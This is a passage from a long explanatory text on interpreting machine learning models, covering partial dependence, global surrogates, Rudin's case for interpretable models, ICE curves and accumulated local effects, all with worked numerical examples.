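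Zhao and Hastie conclude that reading a partial dependence plot causally requires an accurate model and enough knowledge of the subject to defend the back-door condition. They do not regard such a reading as a replacement for a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study. The plot can suggest a causal hypothesis to test in such a study.

### Learning about the world from a model

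Scientists can also learn from a model without making causal claims. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from auditing, in which a sceptical auditor compares the model with known facts or legal standards. A scientist who has already audited the model trusts it enough to use it as a source of information about the phenomenon it predicts.

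In one example, a researcher, Laura, wants to know how language skills relate to maths skills among Portuguese school students. She first fits a straight line, which predicts that a student with one more point in Portuguese will have 0.77 more points in maths (grades run from 0 to 20). That slope directly describes a relationship between the grades. She then trains a neural network on all the available features, which reduces the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9. None of the network's weights corresponds to anything about the students, so she has to study the behaviour of the network as a whole.

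Laura uses a variant called conditional partial dependence. For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over students who have roughly that grade, instead of assigning that grade to every student. Friedman considered this calculation but preferred his own because the conditional average mixes a feature's contribution with those of features associated with it. In the hospital example, the conditional average gives the 3-day difference between smokers and non-smokers instead of the 2-day difference.

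Both figures are correct, since the model predicts that the smokers will stay 3 days longer and adds 2 days for smoking itself. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a scientist asking what can be learned about the outcome from one feature needs the conditional average, because the ordinary one may rely on unrealistic inputs. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* cites a 2020 paper in which Grömping considers ordinary partial dependence conceptually sounder. An engineer checking what the hospital model does with the smoking entry would need the ordinary version.

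Laura's curve suggests that maths grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. Very few students scored below 8, though, so the curve could be flat there only because of a lack of data. To find out, she needs to know how uncertain the curve is.

### How certain is a curve?

An estimated partial dependence curve may differ from the curve for the true relationship for three reasons, according to a paper in Freiesleben's thesis. First, the training method may be biased, meaning that it systematically misses the truth, as a straight line misses a bend. Second, a different sample of training data would have produced a different model. Third, the curve averages over a limited number of cases instead of the whole population. Only the third matters for describing one particular model, but a scientist studying the true relationship has to consider all three.

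The paper estimates the effect of the training sample by training the model again, about 15 times, on different random parts of the data. Each new model gives its own curve, and the spread of the curves at each point shows how much the result depends on the sample. The average of the 15 curves is the final estimate. Because the training sets overlap, the curves resemble one another more than curves from truly new data would, so the paper adds a correction. If $s^2$ is the variance among the $m$ curves at some point, and each model has $n_1$ cases for training and $n_2$ for computing the curve, the variance of the average is approximately

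$$\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2$$

With 15 models, and 63.2% of the cases used for training and 36.8% for the curve, the correction raises the bracketed term from 0.067 to 0.067 + 0.582 = 0.649. This makes the confidence band about three times as wide.

In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, uncorrected 95% bands contained the right value only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the setting, while corrected bands contained it 80% to 98% of the time. Beyond about 20 refitted models, the bands become too narrow again because the data hold only so much information.

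Even a corrected band doesn't account for bias. The "right value" in these simulations was the average curve that the training method would produce over many samples, which can differ from the truth. The paper proves that an unbiased training method gives unbiased curves, but Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test on real data whether a method is unbiased. Assuming that it is, they found that Laura can be confident in her curve between grades 8 and 17, but the true values outside this range could be far from her estimates. Most of the uncertainty came from the model rather than the averaging.

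Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, studied the averaging error more closely. It shrinks in proportion to the number of cases, and if a feature has no interactions in the model, the shape of its curve has no averaging error. In the hospital model, for example, any group of patients, even a single patient, gives a difference of exactly 2 days for smoking. They also addressed a dispute over whether to compute curves on the training data or on data the model has not seen. In their simulations, the bias from using training data was negligible and the larger number of training cases mattered more, although unseen data are safer in theory.

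In the simulations in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), estimated partial dependence curves were closest to the true curves for features that mattered a lot to the outcome. The estimates were worse for unimportant features and when features were correlated.

### Partial dependence and global surrogates

A global surrogate also describes the whole model, by imitating it. It predicts every case, and a reader can see how it combines several features, but it may reach its predictions differently from the model, as Rudin's example of race showed. Partial dependence avoids this problem because it summarises the original model's own outputs instead of fitting a second model. Apart from sampling error, each point on the curve is a true average of those outputs over a stated set of inputs.

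In the hospital example, a surrogate that used only smoking to imitate the four actual predictions would give 3.5 days for non-smokers and 6.5 for smokers, which overstates the effect of smoking by half. If it also used age, it could copy the hospital's model perfectly. A surrogate's results therefore depend heavily on which features it includes, whereas the partial dependence curve for smoking always averages over the other features the model uses.

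A single curve cannot reproduce individual predictions, but a full set of curves can if the model is additive. The partial dependence on age in the hospital model is 2 + age / 20, which is 5 for a 60-year-old. Adding Elena's values on the two curves and subtracting the overall average gives 6 + 5 - 5 = 6 days, her actual prediction. If the model has interactions, the sum will be wrong for some patients. Friedman suggested measuring how closely such combinations of curves match the model's outputs, which is in effect a fidelity test for reading the curves one at a time.

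### Individual questions and general ones

An obvious objection to partial dependence is that individuals cannot use it to answer questions about their own cases. Elena cannot learn from the smoking curve why the model predicts that she will stay 6 days, and a refused applicant cannot learn from an income curve how much she would need to earn to be accepted.

People who use the method reply that it was never meant to explain individual decisions. Friedman offered it as a summary of how a model depends on its inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues list global and local questions separately and suggest different methods for each, such as conditional partial dependence for the general relationship between one feature and the outcome, and counterfactuals for questions about a particular case. The reply is convincing as long as nobody presents an average as an explanation of a decision. In an additive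 model, the curve does apply to Elena, since changing the smoking entry would lower her prediction by the same 2 days as anyone else's. In a model with interactions, the change in her prediction might be different.

Local explanations don't describe the whole model, and collecting more of them doesn't remove this limitation. If a regulator obtained every refusal letter a lender had sent, each with a counterfactual, the letters would cover only people the lender had refused, and none would show how quickly the score changes on the way to approval.

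A single letter can still disprove a general claim. Ben's counterfactual shows that a higher income does not always help, but not how common this is. To find out, the regulator would need a representative sample of applicants, including those the lender approved, and the score each would get at several different incomes. The individual scores would show how many applicants are like Ben, and averaging them at each income would give the partial dependence curve.

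## Why an explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, and the case for simple models

Counterfactuals and partial dependence both leave a complicated model in place and describe part of what it does. Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She wants organisations to use models that people can understand instead.

She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong on some inputs, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, and people would not need the original. If an explanation agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

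Rudin argues that an explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. She thinks ProPublica's surrogate for COMPAS was wrong in this way because it relied on race. She would rather call such surrogates "trends" or "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

COMPAS also shows the practical problems with a model that nobody outside the company can read. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$), and such mistakes sometimes determine who gets bail. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to do that themselves, and many may not know they need to.

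Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these conditions holds:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

That is the whole model, and she reports that its error rates on the county's data are similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can apply it by hand, see that it treats young men differently from young women, and argue about whether it should.

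### Do simple models predict worse?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. If the trade-off were real, insisting on readable models would lead to worse decisions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and it won a prize. She reports that black boxes were no more accurate than interpretable models on those data.

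She had a similar experience when she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model people can follow.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. A finite dataset usually cannot single out one best model, and many different models will predict almost equally well. She calls this collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a plausible argument, but it does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular dataset, and finding one can be hard. CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

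$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can eliminate most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

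All of these comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, and several come from Rudin's own projects, so they cannot settle how simple models compare with the best current methods. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) provides newer evidence, some favoring complex models and some favoring simple ones. Eshbaugh fitted linear surrogates to neural networks trained on synthetic and real data. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models, so in those cases the network's complexity had made it more accurate. But several of the surrogates predicted the actual outcomes even less well than linear models trained directly on the data. That supports Rudin's advice, because someone who wanted a readable model for predictions would have done better to train one on the outcomes than to imitate a black box.

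A faithful surrogate can still predict badly. Suppose a network's predictions have a variance of 90 and its mean squared error is 10. If a surrogate reproduces 90% of that variance, the mean squared difference between its predictions and the network's is 9. If those differences are unrelated to the network's errors, the surrogate's mean squared error is 10 + 9 = 19, almost twice the network's.

Linear models are only the simplest alternative, and an additive model or a small tree might have come closer to Eshbaugh's networks. The size of the gap also depends on the data. When Friedman ruled out interactions, he lost almost no accuracy in predicting shoppers' incomes but a good deal in predicting the titanium content of garnets.

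Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal fits the evidence better because the report is useful whether or not interpretable methods prove as accurate. She expects resistance to both, since a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if anyone could use the model for free. Interpretable models also take more expert time to build, though she thinks the extra time is worth spending to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high.

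### Images, text and very long rule lists

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that a short list of rules about pixels would make no sense, so she proposes redesigning the network. She and her colleagues built a bird-identification network that selects parts of its training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely parts of it resemble the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from.

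The network does reach its answer through the weighted sum, so the explanation is faithful to that step. The prototypes, though, come at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network. A reader can see that the network scored two heads as similar but cannot follow the many layers of calculation behind that score. Text raises the same problem, because a language model also works on raw data rather than a few columns with agreed meanings.

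Models of a readable type can also become too long to read. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that a deep decision tree, or a weighted sum with many terms, may tell people very little. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, but she argues that a long model can still give a short reason for each decision. For example, a lender might have hundreds of rules and refuse anyone who meets at least one of them. One rule might cover applicants with four or more bad past trades, and another those with a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. The lender only has to show a refused applicant one rule that she meets, because that rule would have been enough to refuse her whatever else was in her file.

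This is a local explanation, and it is exactly true. But it loses much of the appeal of simple models, because neither the applicant nor a regulator can take in hundreds of rules. It may also fail as advice. If she meets two rules and learns of only one, she could fix everything it mentions and the lender would still refuse her. A counterfactual would have to get her past both rules, because it describes what would change the decision rather than one sufficient reason for it.

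### Simplicity, accuracy and scope

Each explanation from the long rule list is short and accurate because it covers little. Anyone explaining a black box can also narrow an explanation's scope to keep it short and accurate. Wachter and colleagues compare this trade-off between simplicity, accuracy and scope to a driver asking a stranger the way north. For a short trip, the stranger can just point. On a longer trip, a road that starts out northwards may double back, and on a very long one the driver may do better to ignore the compass and look for a motorway.

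Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a wavy curve that shows how a score depends on a single feature. They fit straight lines to the curve around the same point but over ranges of different widths, and some of the lines slope up while others slope down. Suppose someone wants to lower the score to -10. The line fitted to the point's immediate surroundings predicts that score at a feature value of -2.5, where the real score is 91.5. Two other lines predict that the score is always 0. A fourth predicts -10 near a feature value of 0.9, which is the top of a local peak. A counterfactual gives the right answer, 2.15. But they accept that a counterfactual would not help someone who wanted to know the slope of the curve near their own case.

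We can calculate the trade-off exactly for the lender with two districts by explaining its scores with a straight line that uses only income. If we fit the line to applicants in district A, we get 0.5 + 0.4z, which matches every score in that district. If we fit it to everyone, the slope is 0, because at every income the scores in the two districts are equally far above and below 0.5. The flat line explains none of the variance in scores. It puts everyone exactly on the approval threshold, so it approves everyone and agrees with the lender on only half the applicants. Adding a separate term for district does not help, because the average score is 0.5 in both districts.

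| Explanation | Applicants covered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.4z | district A | 100% |
| 0.5 | both districts | 0% |
| 0.5 + 0.4z in A, 0.5 - 0.4z in B | both districts | 100% |

The explanation in the last row is accurate everywhere, but it is twice as long as the first and is the lender's model itself. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate can smooth away such differences between parts of the data. It recommends that anyone publishing a local surrogate state how they defined the neighbourhood, what share of test cases the surrogate fits acceptably, and where it disagrees with the global picture.

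### How large should a neighbourhood be?

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested how explanations change as the area they cover shrinks. They trained a neural network on a toy problem with two features, then fitted decision trees to its decisions inside circles of different sizes. With no limit on the trees, all of them matched the network well, and the trees for smaller circles were simpler. They found a similar pattern with weighted sums on a diabetes dataset, where surrogates for smaller neighbourhoods could match the model at least as well as those for larger ones, with no more features.

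A feature's weight can change sign as the area grows, so they recommend looking at explanations for a range of sizes instead of choosing one in advance. An explanation for a tiny area can be simple and accurate but useless. Most of this evidence comes from problems with only two features, where the whole model is easy to see.

A small neighbourhood can cause a further problem if the surrogate learns only from real cases. LIME can create as many artificial variants of a case as it needs. Other methods, such as MAPLE, use a fixed set of real cases and give the closest ones more weight, which avoids unrealistic inputs. But a small neighbourhood may contain only a few real cases, and the surrogate may then fit their peculiarities. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, studied how well such explanations work on new cases. They measure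 the error as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\bigr]$$

Computing it involves taking a real case $x$, picking a nearby point $x'$, and using the surrogate built for $x'$ to predict the model's output for $x$. This checks whether an explanation written for one of Ana's neighbours also works for Ana.

Li and colleagues prove that the error on new cases is very likely to be at most the error on the original sample plus a penalty that depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. With $m$ cases, the overlap factor ranges from 1, if all the neighbourhoods coincide, to $\sqrt{m}$, if none overlap. It multiplies a term that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. For 10,000 cases, the penalty therefore ranges from about 0.01 to about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the neighbourhoods never overlap, more data cannot reduce the penalty.

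They then tried linear explanations of neural networks on several regression datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error on the original sample rose steadily, but the error on new cases fell over part of the range, so the narrowest neighbourhood is not always the best. The theory has little bearing on images, whose neighbourhoods hardly overlap in practice. It also concerns the average over many cases, so it guarantees nothing about the explanation that a particular person receives.

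### A theorem about simpler explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a version of the claim that an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong somewhere. It defines an explanation as a function, $g$, that approximates the model, $f$, and measures the complexity of each function by its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$ by more than a fixed constant, $g$ and $f$ give different outputs on at least one input.

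Suppose $g$ and $f$ agreed on every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be greater than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

This is correct, but it follows almost immediately from the definitions, since no description of a function is shorter than its shortest description. It does not show that the models people use are complex in this sense, because $K$ depends on what a network computes and not on how many weights it has. A network with a million weights could have learned exactly the invented lender's two lines, which would then reproduce all of its outputs. Rudin would reply that the lender should use the two lines and drop the network, which is reasonable. Still, an explanation can match every output of a network and be much simpler than the network as its developers built it.

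The theorem also doesn't show how much the errors matter. The one input where explanation and model differ might be an applicant who will never exist. If the two differ only on inputs that never occur, the average error is zero, although Rao claims that it must also be above zero. His lower bound for the worst error is the smallest possible change in any output, which is one wrong answer for a yes-or-no decision but can be arbitrarily close to zero for a score that can take any value.

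He offers a stronger result for functions that assign a random yes or no to each input. His proof shows that an explanation less than about 18% as long as a full list of the answers is almost certain to be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. He claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, but that cannot be right, because an explanation that listed 90% of the answers and guessed "no" for the rest would be wrong about only about 5% of the inputs. A useful model is also far from random, because it has learned regularities from its data.

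Program length is also a doubtful measure of how easily people can understand a rule. A lender could use each application number to pick out a digit of π and approve the applicant if the digit is even. A very short program could do this, but reading the rule would not help most people predict a decision. A table of insurance premiums by age and postcode might have thousands of entries, yet anyone could look up their own premium. Kolmogorov complexity also varies with the programming language, by up to a constant that Rao considers negligible for sufficiently complex functions. The constant may not be negligible for explanations meant for people, because these have to be short.

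Rao uses the same measure to argue that local explanations can be far simpler than global ones. Suppose a model's output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance, and we want an explanation whose error is at most $\delta$ everywhere within a radius $r$ of some case. He claims that the explanation's length need grow only with $\log(Lr/\delta)$. His bound for global explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

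The proof of the local bound works if $r$ is no larger than $\delta/L$. Within that radius, the output cannot change by more than $\delta$, so it is enough to state the model's output for the case itself. In district A, where $L$ is 0.4, allowing an error of 0.01 gives a radius of 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025, so Ana's neighbourhood runs from an income of -0.275 to -0.225. The explanation would be that applicants like her score about 0.40, which is accurate but does not show that income matters.

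For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small balls and describes a program that finds the ball containing the input and returns the value stored for it. He counts the length of the instructions for dividing the area but not of the stored values, although there are roughly $(Lr/\delta)^d$ of them for a model with $d$ features. The proof therefore fails outside neighbourhoods where the model is nearly constant. If the bound held for neighbourhoods of any size, one could contain every input, and global explanations would be just as short. The line 0.5 + 0.4z is a short explanation that covers all of district A, but it works because the model is linear there, not because the district is small.

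Rao advises regulators that a law requiring explanations to be both simple and accurate should state how much error it allows, and for which inputs. This advice does not depend on these proofs.

### Average agreement can hide a group

The size of the error matters, and so does who bears it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a model on 9,900 of 10,000 applicants. Its average fidelity is 99%, but all 100 disagreements could fall on the same group of 100 people, and the surrogate would then be wrong about every one of them. In general, if the overall agreement is $F$ and a group makes up a share $p$ of the cases, the agreement within that group could be as low as

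$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{F-(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

If a surrogate agrees with its model on 99% of people overall, it must agree on at least 98% of any group that makes up half the population, and on at least 80% of any group that makes up 5%. In a group that makes up 1%, it could disagree with the model on everyone. With the 90% agreement in Rudin's example, that could happen in a group as large as a tenth of the population.

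These are the most extreme results that arithmetic allows. The gaps that *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* found in practice were smaller. Rao distinguishes average from worst-case error and proves that the average can never exceed the worst case. A guarantee about the worst case therefore protects everyone, but is much harder to establish, because most models have too many possible inputs to check.

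An investigator can check a surrogate by measuring its fidelity separately for each group, or by comparing its output with the model's for the person who asked for an explanation. The investigator should discard the explanation if the outputs differ, but it may give the wrong reasons even if they match. Rudin is right that a surrogate that agrees with its model in 90% of cases is unreliable if nobody knows where the errors are, but these checks can locate some of them.

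### Local explanations are not always easier to find

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that explaining one decision takes less work than explaining a whole model for some types of model but not for others. One task it analyses is choosing a sufficient subset, a set of features whose values determine the outcome whatever values the other features take. A local subset has to do this for one case, and a global subset for every case.

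In the lender's model, an applicant with an income of exactly 0 scores 0.5 in either district, so income alone is sufficient to explain that approval. Neither feature alone is sufficient to explain Ana's rejection, because changing the other could get her approved. Her local subset therefore contains both features, and so does the global subset.

For linear models, which add up weighted features, the paper proves that selecting global subsets is computationally harder than selecting local ones. The reverse is true for decision trees and neural networks. The proofs rely on standard assumptions, such as that P does not equal NP.

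To make sense of the result for linear models, suppose a model adds up points for yes-or-no features and approves anyone whose total is above a threshold. To explain one approval, we can rank the features by how much they support it and keep the strongest until the others could no longer reverse the decision. To leave a feature out of the global subset, we have to show that it never changes the decision for anybody. That means ruling out every combination of the other features that would bring the total close enough to the threshold for this feature to matter.

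These results describe how computation grows in the worst case, not how long an explanation is or how easily people can follow it. But they do show that questions about a model can be hard to answer even when the model is easy to read. Linear models are a standard example of readable models, yet finding out which of their features ever matter can take a great deal of computation.

### Inaccurate and incomplete explanations

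Rudin's and Rao's arguments both concern explanations meant to reproduce a model's outputs. Such a surrogate predicts the model's output for every input in its scope, and some of those predictions may be wrong. For example, the flat line fitted to both of the lender's districts gives Ana a score of 0.50, when her real score is 0.40.

Ana's counterfactual is a much smaller claim, that the lender would have approved her if her income had been 0 and everything else had stayed the same. This is exactly true, and would be even if the lender's model had a billion weights. A partial dependence value can also be exactly true as a statement about an average, even if large differences between applicants cancel out in it. The argument that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere does not apply to either of them, because neither is meant to reproduce the whole model. Both do leave out most of what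 the model does.

Rudin also objects to incomplete explanations, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. For one photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map may be right about which parts matter, but neither shows what the network does with them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label can make both the explanation method and the network look better than they are.

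Inaccuracy is easier to detect than omission, since anyone who can query the model can compare its outputs with the explanation. Ana's counterfactual would pass that test every time. To learn what it leaves out, she would have to ask a different question, such as what the model's output would have been for her with the same income in district B. Wachter and colleagues themselves do not consider counterfactuals sufficient for people who need to understand how a system works.

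A model that people can read in full is its own explanation, and that explanation has neither fault. A regulator can see from the lender's two lines that a higher income counts against applicants in district B, which the flat line hides. The regulator would still have to ask whether the rule makes sense, because a readable model can be just as wrong about borrowers as a black box.

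## How averages over the whole model hide what happens in particular cases

Suppose a regulator can query the invented lender's model but cannot see its two formulas, 0.5 + 0.4z for district A and 0.5 - 0.4z for district B. The regulator might first draw the partial dependence curve for income. As with the straight line fitted to all applicants, the opposite slopes in the two districts cancel out, and the curve is flat at 0.5. District also appears to have no effect, because the average score is 0.5 whether the regulator sets every applicant's district to A or to B. The regulator then finds that the lender approves 50% of applicants in each district.

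All of these figures are correct, but the approval rates for smaller groups show that the lender refuses every applicant in A with an income below 0 and every applicant in B with an income above 0.

| | Income below 0 | Income above 0 | All incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| District B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both districts | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A flat curve can mean that the model does not use a feature, or that the feature has opposite effects on different people and these cancel out. A lender that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would produce the same two curves. A gentle slope can mean that the feature has a weak effect, or that it has strong effects that partly cancel out. If 60% of applicants lived in A, the income curve would have a slope of 0.6 × 0.4 - 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, although the slope for each applicant would be 0.4 or -0.4, which is five times as steep.

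### One line per case

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the separate lines that partial dependence averages. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the model's output for one case changes as one feature varies and the rest of that case stays the same. For case $i$ and feature $j$, it is

$$f_i(v)=f\bigl(v,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

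The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves over all cases, so anyone who has computed it has already made the queries needed to plot the individual curves. In the lender example, the lines for the two districts cross, and the average is a flat line through the point where they meet.

Ana's line reaches the approval threshold at an income of 0, which is her counterfactual. The line also shows what she would score at any other income if she stayed in district A. An ICE curve is therefore a local explanation with a wider scope than a counterfactual, and a plot of many such curves begins to describe the whole model.

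Goldstein and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 simulated cases. One feature raised the outcome by 5 per unit when a second feature was positive and lowered it by 5 per unit when the second was negative. They trained a model made of many small decision trees. The first feature seemed hardly to matter in the model's partial dependence curve, but the individual curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

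Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine, and a conventional analysis had found no statistically significant difference between the two. They trained a model to predict each patient's depression score after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The partial dependence on treatment was flat. For individual patients, however, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between -3 and +3 points, a range that covers almost 20% of the scores in the data. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

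With so few patients and so many features, a flexible model might produce crossing lines by chance. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this with a line-up test. They fitted a model in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, used it to generate 19 artificial datasets, trained their flexible model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. If the treatment effect were the same for everyone, a viewer would have a one in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. Goldstein and colleagues judged the real plot clearly identifiable, which is evidence that the effect does differ between patients. The test did not establish that marital status was the reason, and nobody assigned treatments on that basis to see whether patients improved.

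### Measuring the spread

ICE curves often start at different heights, which makes it hard to see whether their slopes differ. In a model of Boston house prices, the partial dependence on the age of an area's homes was nearly flat, and the individual curves overlapped. When Goldstein and colleagues shifted all the curves to start at the same point, some clearly rose and others fell, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas of larger homes and fall in areas of smaller ones.

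The spread of the shifted lines gives a measure of heterogeneity. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) subtracts each line's own average instead of its starting value. Let $h_i(v)$ be the line for case $i$ after this subtraction, and $\bar h(v)$ the average of all $n$ such lines at $v$. The heterogeneity of feature $j$ at the value $v$, and its root mean square over all values of the feature, are

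$$H_j(v)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_i(v)-\bar h(v)\bigr)^2}\qquad\qquad H_j=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H_j(X_j)^2\bigr]}$$

Both are in the same units as the model's output. Each line in the lender example averages 0.5, so subtracting that average leaves 0.4z for applicants in A and -0.4z for applicants in B. These two values average 0, and each is 0.4|z| away from 0, so the spread at income z is 0.4|z|. It is 0 in the middle of the income range and 0.4 at either end. Since z² averages 1/3 over the range, the overall figure is $\sqrt{0.16/3}$, or about 0.23. That is also the standard deviation of the scores, so the flat curve shows none of the variation in the lender's scores.

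Lines can differ in height without any interaction, as the smoking lines of older and younger patients do in the hospital model. Subtracting the averages removes these differences, and Heiß and colleagues note that any remaining spread comes only from interactions with the feature in question.

Averaging over a whole model can hide differences between cases, which researchers call "aggregation bias". In data on bicycle rentals, for example, demand on working days peaks at the morning and evening commute, while on days off it has one broad peak around midday. A single curve for the average effect of the hour of the day mixes the two patterns.

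### When individual lines are not enough

A plot of thousands of lines is unreadable, so people usually plot a random sample of them. Goldstein and colleagues plotted a fraction of the lines for a dataset of 5,000 wines. But a sample can miss a small group. Suppose a model treats 50 of 5,000 people differently from the rest. A random sample of 100 lines then has about a 36% chance of including none of those 50.

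The heterogeneity formula uses every line, but a small group has little effect on it. If 1% of the lender's applicants lived in district B, the heterogeneity of income would fall from 0.23 to about 0.05. The partial dependence curve would be 0.5 + 0.392z, which is almost exactly right for district A. At an income of 0.5, the curve would be at about 0.70, but applicants in B would score 0.30 and the lender would refuse them all.

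Even a clear spread does not show which features cause it. Colouring the lines by a feature helps if that feature alone separates the rising lines from the falling ones. But suppose that a higher income helps married homeowners and single tenants, and hurts all other applicants. If the four combinations of marital status and home ownership are equally common, colouring the lines by either feature would give an equal mixture of rising and falling lines in both colours. The pattern appears only if the investigator uses both features at once, and a model with dozens of features has many combinations to try.

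*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, recommends adding ICE curves to partial dependence plots or drawing a separate curve for each value of a second feature. Other methods search automatically for ways to split the data so that the ICE curves within each part are nearly parallel.

ICE curves also have a problem that splitting them by group may not solve. Most points on a line describe an altered case that may never occur. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each line with a dot at the case's real value. In one simulation, they left out all cases in which two features were both positive. The model still predicted a steep rise in this empty region, where the lines had no dots.

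### Averages over people who could not exist

When features are strongly related, partial dependence averages over unrealistic combinations of their values. For example, its value at 30 years of employment includes the model's output for 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment, and the model has to extrapolate to produce that output.

Suppose a model's score for any real applicant is age plus years of employment. If the inputs imply that someone started work before the age of 16, the model returns 0. An investigator has data on four applicants, aged 30, 40, 50 and 60, who have worked for 5, 15, 25 and 35 years respectively.

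At 10 years of employment, all four altered applicants are possible, and their average score is 55. At 30 years, the two youngest would have had to start work at ages 0 and 10, so they score 0. The other two score 80 and 90, and the average of all four drops to 42.5. At 40 years, only the oldest is possible, and the average is 25. The curve therefore makes long employment look like a disadvantage, although the model adds a point to every real applicant's score for each year of employment.

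Conditional partial dependence would avoid the impossible applicants, but it would mix in the effect of age, as it did for smokers in the hospital model. Here it would rise from 35 for the applicant with 5 years of employment to 95 for the one with 35 years, or 2 points a year instead of 1.

### Accumulated local effects

To avoid both problems, Apley (2016) introduced accumulated local effects (ALE) in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The calculation for one feature has five steps.

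1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's lower end and once with it at the upper end. Leave the case's other features as they are, and subtract the first output from the second.
3. Average these differences over the cases in the interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages. The running total at each point is the height of the curve.
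5. Move the whole curve up or down so that its average over the data is 0.

If $b_0, b_1, \dots$ are the ends of the intervals, $I_k$ is the set of $n_k$ cases in interval $k$, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, the curve is

$$ALE_j(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Bigl[f\bigl(b_k,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)-f\bigl(b_{k-1},x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)\Bigr]-c$$

where $c$ is the constant that step 5 subtracts.

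In the employment example, we can use 10-year intervals, with one applicant in each. The 30-year-old has worked for 5 years, so we enter 0 and 10 years and get scores of 30 and 40. For the 40-year-old, we enter 10 and 20 years and get 50 and 60. The score rises by 10 in every interval.

| Years of employment | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 45 | 55 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 25 |
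| ALE before step 5 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

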